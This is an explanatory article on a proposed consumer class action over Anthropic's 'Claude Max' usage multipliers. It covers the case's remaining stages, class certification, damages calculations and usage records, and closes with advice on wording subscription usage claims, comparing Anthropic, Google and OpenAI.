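To revive the claim, the plaintiffs would need to identify a specific reduction, show that it took effect during a month Kahn or Smith had already paid for, and estimate how much usage he lost. They would also need to explain why the reduction was unfair. The most promising evidence would show that Anthropic sold subscriptions with the higher limit without disclosing that it had already planned to cut it, because the right to change a limit does not obviously include a right to hide a planned change.

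## What must be proved before subscribers are paid

Claude Max subscribers have nothing to claim at present. *Anthropic Claude Max Usage Class Action Lawsuit 2026* (Levine, 2026) said so in July, when no class had been certified and no settlement reached, and the November ruling did not change that. Unless Anthropic settles, other subscribers will get money from this case only if Kahn and Smith persuade Tse to certify a class, prove that Anthropic misled class members or broke its contract with them, and establish how much money they lost.

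If Tse certifies a class for damages, everyone who fits its definition automatically belongs to it unless they opt out, and those who stay in are bound by the result even if Anthropic wins. Until Tse rules on certification, a rule the US Supreme Court adopted in American Pipe v. Utah (1974) pauses the deadline for subscribers to file their own lawsuits.

### The remaining stages

1. Amended complaint: Kahn and Smith had until 2 December 2026 to rewrite the dismissed claims, according to Radar Digital. The docket will show whether they did.
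2. Anthropic's answer: this is due by 16 December if they did not amend. An amended complaint filed on the last day would bring the same deadline, but Anthropic could respond with another motion to dismiss.
3. Discovery: the two sides exchange documents and data, question witnesses under oath and hire experts.
4. Class certification: the plaintiffs ask Tse to let them represent other subscribers. The losing side can ask the Ninth Circuit to review his decision immediately, but the appeals court can decline.
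5. Summary judgment: either side can ask Tse to decide a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Anthropic could ask for this before certification, but a win at that point would bind only Kahn and Smith.
6. Trial or settlement: *Karl Kahn v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026), the original complaint, demands a jury. If the parties settle for a class instead, Tse has to find the deal fair, and class members can object to it.

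Neither Radar Digital nor Constantin gives a date for certification or trial, but another proposed class action in San Francisco, against the health insurer Blue Shield of California, gives some idea of the pace. In *Roiz et al. v. California Physicians Service et al* (2026), Judge William Orrick heard a motion to dismiss on 5 August 2026. He set a 27 May 2027 deadline for fact discovery and gave the plaintiffs until 16 December 2027 to request certification, more than 16 months after the hearing. At the same pace, Kahn and Smith would request certification in about March 2028.

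The best-known class action against Anthropic moved faster. Three authors sued on 19 August 2024 over pirated books Anthropic had used in developing Claude, according to Justia's *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC*. The judge certified a class, and Anthropic settled in August 2025 for around $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. The court gave final approval in July 2026, almost two years after the authors sued, and Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts the lawyers' share at roughly $101.5 million.

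That settlement is a poor guide to what Max subscribers might get. Copyright law lets owners of registered works claim a minimum sum for each infringed work without proving what they lost. Kahn and Smith have to prove a loss, and it may be less than $100 a month per subscriber.

### Why the case is in open court

Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. The US Supreme Court upheld such terms in AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), and they usually end a consumer class action before a judge considers its merits.

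Kahn quotes a clause from Anthropic's Consumer Terms in which subscribers and Anthropic agree that disputes "will be resolved exclusively in the state or federal courts located in San Francisco". The quoted passage contains no arbitration clause or ban on class actions, and an arbitration requirement elsewhere in the terms would conflict with the word "exclusively". Anthropic has also acted as though it has no right to arbitration. It moved twice to dismiss the case, and a company that asks a judge to rule on the merits risks losing any right it had to arbitrate.

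The same clause helps the plaintiffs with another common problem, which is that consumer law varies from state to state. Kahn estimates that only 18% of the proposed class lives in California. In Mazza v. American Honda (2012), the Ninth Circuit threw out a nationwide class of car buyers partly because the trial judge had applied California law to people who bought their cars elsewhere. Anthropic's terms apply California law to all its American subscribers and have them waive claims under other laws. Anthropic could still argue that the clause covers only the contract claim, but in Nedlloyd Lines v. Superior Court (1992) the California Supreme Court applied a similar clause to related claims as well.

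### Who would be in the class

Kahn's June complaint proposed a class of "natural persons" in the United States who bought Max 5x or Max 20x on claude.com or in Claude's desktop app on or after 9 April 2025. The class includes people who upgraded from another plan and individuals who bought Max for their jobs. It excludes companies and does not cover purchases made through a phone app. The September complaint may define the class differently. Tse's order, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, refers only to "a putative class of Claude Max subscribers".

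The rules for certification are in Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Every class must meet four requirements:

- The class is too large for its members to sue together in the ordinary way.
- Its members share at least one legal or factual question that a court can answer for all of them at once.
- The named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the other members' claims.
- The named plaintiffs and their lawyers will protect the other members' interests.

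A class that wants damages must meet two more requirements. The shared questions must matter more than the questions that differ from person to person (predominance), and a class action must be a better way to resolve the dispute than the alternatives. The plaintiffs need evidence for every requirement, since Tse will no longer assume that their allegations are true.

Some of the requirements for a class action should be easy to meet. Kahn believes the class has thousands of members, and courts often accept a few dozen. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover $30 or $140 a month, so separate lawsuits are not a realistic alternative. Subscribers' claims also share the central questions of what "20x more usage" meant and how much usage each plan gave.

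Typicality is harder because Kahn and Smith are in different positions. Until Kahn fixes his CLRA claim, Smith would have to represent Max 20x buyers under that statute, though he is only known to have bought Max 5x. Judges sometimes allow this when the products are similar and the seller advertised them the same way. But the evidence may show that Max 5x always gave five times Pro's weekly usage while Max 20x fell short. The two groups would then have very different cases, and Tse might certify only Max 20x buyers or divide the class by plan.

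### Whether the buyers are similar enough

Anthropic's best chance of defeating certification is to show that the subscribers differ in ways that would require thousands of separate inquiries.

Subscribers differ most clearly in when they bought the plan. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025, as Engadget reported, so the class period begins about 20 weeks before any weekly cap existed. Someone who bought Max 20x in April 2025 and cancelled in July may have received everything the plaintiffs say Anthropic promised.

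The plaintiffs can solve most of this by starting the class later, or by counting only payments made after the limits took effect. They also need an end date, because the June class definition runs "to the present" and Anthropic began publishing weekly multiples in November 2026. It is harder to decide whether the class should include subscribers who joined early and kept renewing. They paid for months with a weekly limit after Anthropic had emailed them about it, though the plaintiffs would answer that the email did not reveal the multiple.

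Work use matters only for the CLRA claim. The plaintiffs could propose a smaller CLRA class of personal users and ask members to confirm their purpose on a claim form. Anthropic would object that it has a right to challenge those answers, and that many people use one subscription for both work and hobbies. In Briseno v. ConAgra Foods (2017), a case about cooking oil whose buyers rarely kept receipts, the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs need not show in advance an easy way to identify every class member. That ruling helps the plaintiffs with identifying personal users, but the individual questions about why each person subscribed would remain.

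Many subscribers may never have come near a weekly cap. Anthropic predicted in July 2025 that the limits would affect fewer than 5% of users, and it can argue that the others lost nothing. The plaintiffs would likely reply that all subscribers overpaid when they bought the plan, because they received less usage than they paid for, even if they would never have used the full amount.

The Ninth Circuit accepted this kind of reasoning in Nguyen v. Nissan North America (2019). A driver alleged that Nissan had sold cars with a defective clutch, and the trial judge refused to certify a class, partly because the damages model did not account for buyers whose clutches had worked well. The Ninth Circuit reversed because, on the driver's theory, the harm was paying for a car with a hidden defect, whether or not the clutch had failed. Kahn and Smith can make the same argument about a weekly limit that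 a subscriber has not reached. Their position is somewhat weaker because a defective clutch is worth less to every driver, while a subscriber who wanted only longer sessions received them.

Buyers also saw different pages, and some may have read the per-session explanation before paying. In Mazza, the Ninth Circuit would not presume that all the car buyers had relied on Honda's advertising, because the campaign was small and many had probably never seen it.

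This is the objection the plaintiffs are best placed to answer. Their proposed class includes only people who bought through claude.com or the desktop app, where Anthropic put the multiplier on the purchase screens. In Vasquez v. Superior Court (1971), salesmen had recited the same memorised pitch to people who bought freezers and frozen food. The California Supreme Court held that a judge could infer that the whole group had relied on the pitch if it was false and important enough to influence a reasonable buyer. A purchase screen is more uniform than a memorised pitch, but the plaintiffs would have to show that its wording stayed the same throughout the class period, and so far the evidence comes mostly from spring 2026.

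The contract claim may be the easiest to certify, because it does not depend on what each buyer believed or relied on. If every buyer saw the same order screen and accepted the same terms, Tse or a jury can decide for all of them what "20x more usage" meant.

If Tse refuses to certify a class for damages, Kahn and Smith could still ask him to certify one for an injunction. An injunction class does not have to meet the predominance requirement, but its members would get a change in Anthropic's practices and no money. Kahn and Smith could also continue with their own claims.

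### How to measure the loss

California courts commonly measure buyers' loss from an overstated quantity in two ways. For breach of contract, a court tries to give buyers what the promise was worth, so it compares the value promised with the value delivered. For misrepresentation, it usually compares the price buyers paid with the value of what they received.

This example is an illustration, not an estimate of what any subscriber would get. One unit is the usage Pro provides in a month for $20. With Max 20x, Anthropic promised 20 units for $200, or $10 each. Based on the Sonnet 4 figures in its July 2025 emails, the plan provided six units.

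- Valued at the advertised price, the 14 missing units were worth 14 × $10 = $140 a month.
- Valued at Pro's price, the six units delivered were worth 6 × $20 = $120, so the buyer overpaid by $80 a month.

The results differ because of the bulk discount. The first method prices the units buyers received at the advertised $10 each, while the second uses Pro's full price of $20. Max 5x had no discount, since $100 for five units is also $20 each. It delivered 3.5 units, so the loss is $30 under both methods.

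The next table adds the weekly multiples of five and ten that Anthropic published in late 2026, in case its records show that these applied all along.

| Plan | Units promised | Units delivered | Monthly loss at the advertised unit price | Monthly loss at Pro's unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max 20x, July 2025 hours | 20 | 6 | $140 | $80 |
| Max 20x, late 2026 multiple | 20 | 10 | $100 | $0 |
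| Max 5x, July 2025 hours | 5 | 3.5 | $30 | $30 |
| Max 5x, late 2026 multiple | 5 | 5 | $0 | $0 |

If Max 20x always gave ten times Pro's weekly usage, its buyers lost either $100 a month or nothing, depending on which method is used to calculate damages. The second method gives no loss because ten times Pro's usage, at Pro's price, costs exactly the $200 they paid. The contract claim would then be worth far more to them than the misrepresentation claim, because it gives them a better chance of recovering the $100 under the first method.

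Individual claims are small under either method. Kahn would have made about four monthly payments for Max 5x and two for Max 20x before he sued. On the July 2025 figures, he lost $280 (4 × $30 + 2 × $80), or $400 if the Max 20x loss was $140 a month. This ignores any credit he received when he changed plans partway through a month.

The plaintiffs could seek a full refund, since Kahn's complaint defines CLRA damages as "all amounts paid" for Max. He is unlikely to get one, because he had access to Claude throughout and courts normally subtract the value of what a buyer received. He also alleges that he sometimes bought extra usage after reaching his limits. Anthropic's billing records would show such purchases, but someone would have to work out how many of them each subscriber would have avoided with a true twentyfold allowance.

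### Why Anthropic could argue for less

The $140 loss in the example assumes that Max buyers paid only for weekly usage. But Anthropic delivered the full session multiplier, and larger sessions have value of their own. Suppose half of the $200 paid for larger sessions and half for more total usage. The buyer received all of the first half and 6/20 of the second, so the loss falls to $100 × 14/20 = $70. The 50% share is hypothetical, and the true share could be higher or lower. Max also included other benefits, such as early access to new features.

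Anthropic can also argue that its old wording may not have raised the price. Radar Digital reported that the $200 plan still costs $200 now that Anthropic describes it more clearly, as giving ten times Pro's weekly usage. The plaintiffs can reply that the product changed at the same time, because Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified accounts. Prices for AI services may also have changed for other reasons since Kahn subscribed.

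Experts often try to settle such disputes with a survey called a conjoint analysis. They ask people to choose among imaginary plans that differ in price, session limits, weekly limits and other features. The choices show how much people would pay for each feature. An expert for the plaintiffs could compare a plan described as "20x more usage per month" with one described as "20x per session and 6x per week". The difference in what people would pay is an estimate of the overpayment that accounts for the value of larger sessions. Anthropic's expert would probably reply that a survey measures what buyers will pay, while the market price also depends on what sellers will accept.

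The survey does not have to be finished before certification. In Lytle v. Nutramax Laboratories (2024), which concerned a joint supplement for dogs, the Ninth Circuit upheld certification of a class whose expert had designed a conjoint analysis but not yet carried it out.

The calculation has to match the legal claim. In Comcast v. Behrend (2013), cable customers had four theories of how Comcast had raised prices, and their expert calculated a single figure for all four. Only one theory survived, and the US Supreme Court rejected the class because the figure did not isolate the harm from that theory. Kahn and Smith face a similar risk because Tse dismissed their claim about limits that tightened during a paid month. Unless they revive it, their expert has to leave out the loss from those tighter limits.

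The Consumer Terms cap liability at $1,200 for someone who paid for Max 20x throughout, which could reduce what long-standing subscribers get. A person who subscribed from September 2025 to October 2026 made 14 payments. A loss of $140 per payment would total $1,960, which is over the cap, but a loss of $80 per payment would total only $1,120. The cap is most likely to matter for the contract claim, because the CLRA voids any agreement to waive the rights it gives consumers.

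### The records that would settle the facts

The most useful document would be a dated history of the session and weekly limits on each plan, in whatever unit Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic must have these totals, because it shows subscribers what percentage of each limit they have used. Dividing each Max plan's weekly limit by Pro's would give the true weekly multiple for every week since August 2025. That figure would replace the plaintiffs' calculations from estimated hours and show whether Smith's plan ever fell short of the advertised multiple.

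Usage logs would show how many subscribers reached a weekly limit and how often. If few did, Anthropic could argue that the limit rarely mattered. Evidence that many Max 20x buyers reached it would help the plaintiffs, though their theory of overpayment does not depend on it.

Other records would help show what buyers understood. Old versions of the purchase screens would show which buyers saw which wording, and website logs could show how many opened the help article on Max before paying. The plaintiffs will also want internal messages about the phrase "per session". If Anthropic's staff considered adding it to the checkout page but decided against it, their reasons could matter a great deal to the negligent misrepresentation claim. If Anthropic tested both wordings and sold just as many subscriptions with "per session" on the page, that would be strong evidence that omitting the phrase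 cost buyers little.

Anthropic will probably ask Tse to keep much of this confidential, as companies usually do with commercial data. Subscribers may therefore first see the real weekly multiples in the class certification filings, if those are public.

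## How to word and check a usage claim

Anthropic could probably have avoided most of this dispute with one more line on its checkout screen. Going by its July 2025 estimates, the line for Max 20x might have read "20 times Pro's usage in each five-hour session, about 6 times per week". Someone writing a usage claim can get to a line like that in five steps, and a buyer or journalist can use the same steps to test one:

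1. Name the unit, the period and the baseline.
2. Find the cap that binds first, meaning the one a customer reaches while the other caps still have room.
3. Put any qualification beside the claim.
4. Say how the limits may change.
5. Let buyers measure their use.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long given advertisers similar advice about qualifications. It also took action against two phone companies, TracFone and AT&T Mobility, that advertised limited data plans as "unlimited". Tse is applying California law, so the FTC's advice does not bind him, but it is a sensible standard for anyone writing a sales page.

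### Unit, period and baseline

A number such as 20x means little unless the reader knows what the seller is counting, over what period, and against what baseline. The phrase "5x or 20x more usage than Pro" includes a baseline but no unit or period.

The lawsuit arose because Anthropic didn't say what time period its usage claim covered. Anthropic also didn't give a unit, which makes the lawsuit harder to resolve, since "usage" could mean messages, hours or tokens. If Anthropic had published each plan's allowance in tokens, the two sides would have had little reason to argue about how much Max delivered.

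Naming a baseline does not help much if the seller can change it, as Anthropic can with Pro's limits. A writer who uses a multiple should therefore also give the baseline's size, even as a rough range.

Anthropic has since added a benefit to its larger plans that is much easier to check. By late November 2026, the $100 plan included API credits worth $100 a month, and the $200 plan included $200 a month. The API lets customers' own software use Claude. Anthropic publishes its per-token prices, so buyers can work out what the credits will pay for without knowing anything about Pro.

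A smaller problem is that a pedantic reader may take "5x more" to mean six times as much. Anthropic's current help article on the $100 plan avoids this with the phrase "five times the Pro plan's usage".

### The cap that binds first

A single multiple can't describe a plan with two caps, because how much more usage a subscriber gets than on Pro depends on how many sessions they fill in a week.

Call that number of sessions k. If Pro's weekly limit allows N full sessions, a Pro subscriber can use k sessions' worth, up to N. A plan with session multiplier m and weekly multiplier w provides k × m Pro sessions' worth, up to N × w. The multiple the subscriber gets is therefore:

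min(k × m, N × w) / min(k, N)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The table uses the plaintiffs' weekly multiples of 3.5 and 6 and the earlier assumption that Pro allows ten full sessions a week.

| Sessions filled per week | Multiple of Pro on Max 5x | Multiple of Pro on Max 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 7 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 6 |

On these assumptions, the advertised multiple of 20 is accurate for people who fill three or fewer sessions a week, and it falls steadily for people who fill more. The heaviest users, who have the most reason to pay $200, get the smallest multiple. Someone who never fills a session on Pro gets no extra usage from either Max plan.

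A seller should do this calculation for its heaviest customers before choosing a number. If the answer differs from the multiple per session, the seller can advertise the lower number or give both.

The same test applies to announcements. When Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits in Claude Code in May 2026, subscribers who were already reaching their weekly limits got no more usage per week until Anthropic raised those limits too.

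Caps on particular models also matter. The $200 plan now gives ten times Pro's weekly limit, but only half of that can be used on Fable, so a subscriber who uses only Fable gets five times Pro's weekly limit.

### Putting the qualification beside the claim

FTC staff set out their advice on web advertising in *.com Disclosures* (2013), a revision of guidance from 2000. In a blog post introducing it, the FTC stressed that the principles of consumer protection had stayed the same despite changes in technology.

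The FTC advised advertisers to build a limitation into the claim itself when they can, rather than disclose it separately, according to a summary on the law firm blog Alston Privacy. Anthropic could have done this by adding two words, "per session", which it was already using on other pages. The FTC also told advertisers to assume that people do not read a whole website, just as they do not read every word on a printed page.

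Its staff advised against putting a qualification behind a link if it is integral to the claim. For other details, they recommended labeling the link so that people know why it matters, showing the information straight away on the linked page, and checking how many visitors click. Anthropic's footnote fell short of this because it linked to tips on making an allowance last, and the per-session explanation was one link further on. Tse also objected to how far away the explanation was.

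The TracFone case shows the risk of putting a limit where few customers will look. TracFone was the largest prepaid phone company in the United States, with about 25 million subscribers. In 2009 it began advertising "unlimited talk, text, and data" for about $45 a month, according to the FTC. Design World reported that the FTC alleged TracFone generally slowed customers' data after one to three gigabytes and cut it off after four or five. Customers' speeds fell by 60%, and sometimes by 90%.

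TracFone disclosed no limits until September 2013, according to Fortune (2015). Even then, it often printed them in very small type or on the back of packages and cards. The FTC also alleged that TracFone had no technical reason to slow customers' data, and cited internal documents about the need to "reduce the high costs associated" with unlimited data. In January 2015 TracFone agreed to refund customers $40 million and to disclose its limits clearly.

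Jessica Rich, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in an interview quoted by RV Mobile Internet that the case was about false advertising. She said the agency would not challenge a company that slowed data on an "unlimited" plan if it disclosed the practice very clearly.

The FTC sued AT&T Mobility in October 2014, alleging that since 2011 it had slowed data for some customers on unlimited plans after they used as little as two gigabytes in a billing period. The FTC said this affected more than 3.5 million customers. AT&T denied wrongdoing and argued that the agency had no authority to bring the case, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2018. AT&T later settled. It may no longer advertise the speed or amount of its data without prominently disclosing any significant restrictions, and it cannot hide them in small print or behind links.

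Both companies settled, so neither case produced a ruling on whether the advertising was deceptive. Anthropic is also in a better position than they were, because Max 20x did provide twenty times Pro's allowance in each session, while a customer whose data slows after two gigabytes has not received unlimited data over any period. In all three cases, the company put the fuller explanation, once it gave one, where a buyer could easily miss it.

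### Saying how limits may change

Sellers of AI subscriptions have good reasons to adjust usage limits, since new models can cost more to run and demand is hard to predict. But a buyer can plan around a change only if the seller says which limits may change, how much notice it will give, and whether a change can take effect during a month the buyer has already paid for.

Anthropic warns buyers that it may add usage caps at its discretion, but a new cap could still take effect at any time and be any size. Anthropic could promise 30 days' notice before cutting usage, as it already does before raising prices, since both reduce what subscribers get for their money.

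Announcements should also give the old, new and normal limits in one sentence, so that readers can compare the new limit with both of the others. For example, the permanent weekly limit that Anthropic set for Claude Code in September 2026 was higher than the standard limit but lower than the one in its summer promotion. The headline of Saini's report mentioned only the 25% rise over the standard limit.

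Google's customers learned of a new usage limit when they reached it. Google sells a subscription called Google AI Ultra, which gives larger allowances in Antigravity, a programming tool that can run Anthropic's Claude models as well as Google's own. On Google's developer forum, a subscriber started a thread titled *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?* and quoted Google's description of the plan, which promised a quota "refreshed every five hours" and "No weekly rate limit". But the subscriber's quota for Claude models would not refresh for another two days and one hour. A later post reported that Google had changed "No weekly rate limit" to "Highest weekly rate limits".

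### Letting buyers measure their use

Anthropic shows subscribers what percentage of each limit they have used and when it resets. This is enough for them to avoid unexpectedly reaching a limit in the middle of a job, but not to check a multiplier, because they don't know how much usage each limit allows.

A subscriber who changes plans can compare the two weekly allowances by doing the same job on both plans. If the job uses p% of the weekly limit on the smaller plan and q% on the larger one, the larger plan's allowance is p/q times the smaller plan's. For example, if a job uses 12% on Pro and 2% on Max 20x, the Max 20x allowance would be six times the Pro allowance.

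The job should be big, because small readings are imprecise if the meter rounds to whole percentages. A reading of 2% could then mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and the multiple in the example could be anywhere from about 4.6 to 8.3. With readings of 60% and 10%, the range narrows to about 5.7 to 6.4. Both runs should use the same model and take place when no promotion is changing the limits. Some subscribers can use a "limit reset" to refill a limit early, which would spoil the comparison.

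A convenient time to run the test is when upgrading from the $100 plan to the $200 plan, because Anthropic charges only a prorated amount for the rest of the billing month. Few customers will go to this trouble, and it would be far simpler for Anthropic to show every plan's limits in the same unit.

### The new names and limits

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic dropped the multipliers from its plan names, renaming Max 5x "Max" and Max 20x "Ultra". It moved existing subscribers over automatically and kept the prices at $100 and $200 a month. "Max" used to cover both plans and now means only the cheaper one, which may confuse anyone comparing current pages with older ones.

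Anthropic also removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts, but Pro and Max still have one. Most existing subscribers got this change on the first day. In *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) described how verification works. Anthropic's system automatically checks things like account and payment history to prevent fraud and abuse, and an account has a temporary limit until it passes. Confirming a phone number at checkout is a separate step and does not remove that limit. Subscribers can tell they have passed when the "Current session" bar disappears from their usage page.

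Verified subscribers no longer have a session multiplier to misunderstand. The disadvantage is that they can now use up a whole week's allowance in a day or two.

The new wording still has a weakness, because Anthropic lists "No 5-hour limit" for Ultra in its pricing table but mentions only in a footnote that this applies to verified accounts. Most people reading a pricing page are deciding whether to buy, and new customers are the most likely to have unverified accounts. According to 林, Anthropic has not published a fixed number of days for verification, so a customer who buys Ultra for a deadline this week can't be sure of getting the main benefit in time. Adding "once verified" to the table would fix the wording.

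Anthropic announced the new names a week before Tse's ruling, so the ruling cannot have prompted them. The lawsuit was already more than four months old, but Constantin, writing for The Next Web, mentioned the renaming as a separate matter. 凤凰网's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) attributed the renaming to competition for subscribers, since OpenAI had announced more generous limits the day before.

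### Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compared

The table applies the five steps to the $200 Claude plan, before and after the renaming, and to Google AI Ultra, using the wording subscribers quoted on the forum. One of those subscribers was using Claude Opus 4.6, well behind the current Opus 5.5, so Google may have changed its wording since.

| Step | Max 20x, spring 2026 | Ultra, 25 November 2026 | Google AI Ultra in Antigravity, undated forum posts |
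|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | None ("usage") | None (a multiple of Pro) | None ("quota") |
| Period | None on the purchase screens | One week | Five hours, with a weekly limit acknowledged later |
| Baseline | Pro | Pro | None ("highest") |
| Cap that binds first for heavy users | Weekly, with no multiple given | Weekly, at ten times Pro's | Weekly for Claude models, with no size given |
| Place of the qualification | Two links away | Same table, with a footnote about verification | In the plan description, after users had met the limit |
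| Changes | At Anthropic's discretion | At Anthropic's discretion | New wording followed complaints |
| Measuring use | Percentage of each limit | Percentage of each limit | Time until the quota refreshes |

Anthropic's present wording is clearly better than its old wording, and more informative than Google's. Google's phrase "highest weekly rate limits" would be accurate even if Ultra gave only slightly more than the next plan down. In another thread, *Google AI Ultra changed limits?*, a reply that appears to come from Google offered "generous limits" for one model on the cheaper Pro plan and "consistent, high-volume access" on Ultra. Such vague phrases are hard to disprove, which makes them safer for Google in court than a number, but they are nearly useless to someone deciding how much to spend.

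The day before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI made its own about ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had doubled the usage allowances on its Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500 plans. Each increase is relative to that plan's previous allowance, so existing customers can tell that they will get more, but the comparison does not help new customers choose between the plans. If all three allowances doubled, their relative sizes stayed the same. A heavy user would also need to know whether OpenAI had doubled every cap or only the one covering the shortest period.

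Tibo, who runs Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI, replied to Anthropic's announcement by saying Anthropic would do better to introduce a 28-day reset. He may only have been teasing a competitor. But a 28-day allowance would nearly match the monthly billing period, and a multiplier applied to it would mean roughly what Kahn and Smith say they expected.
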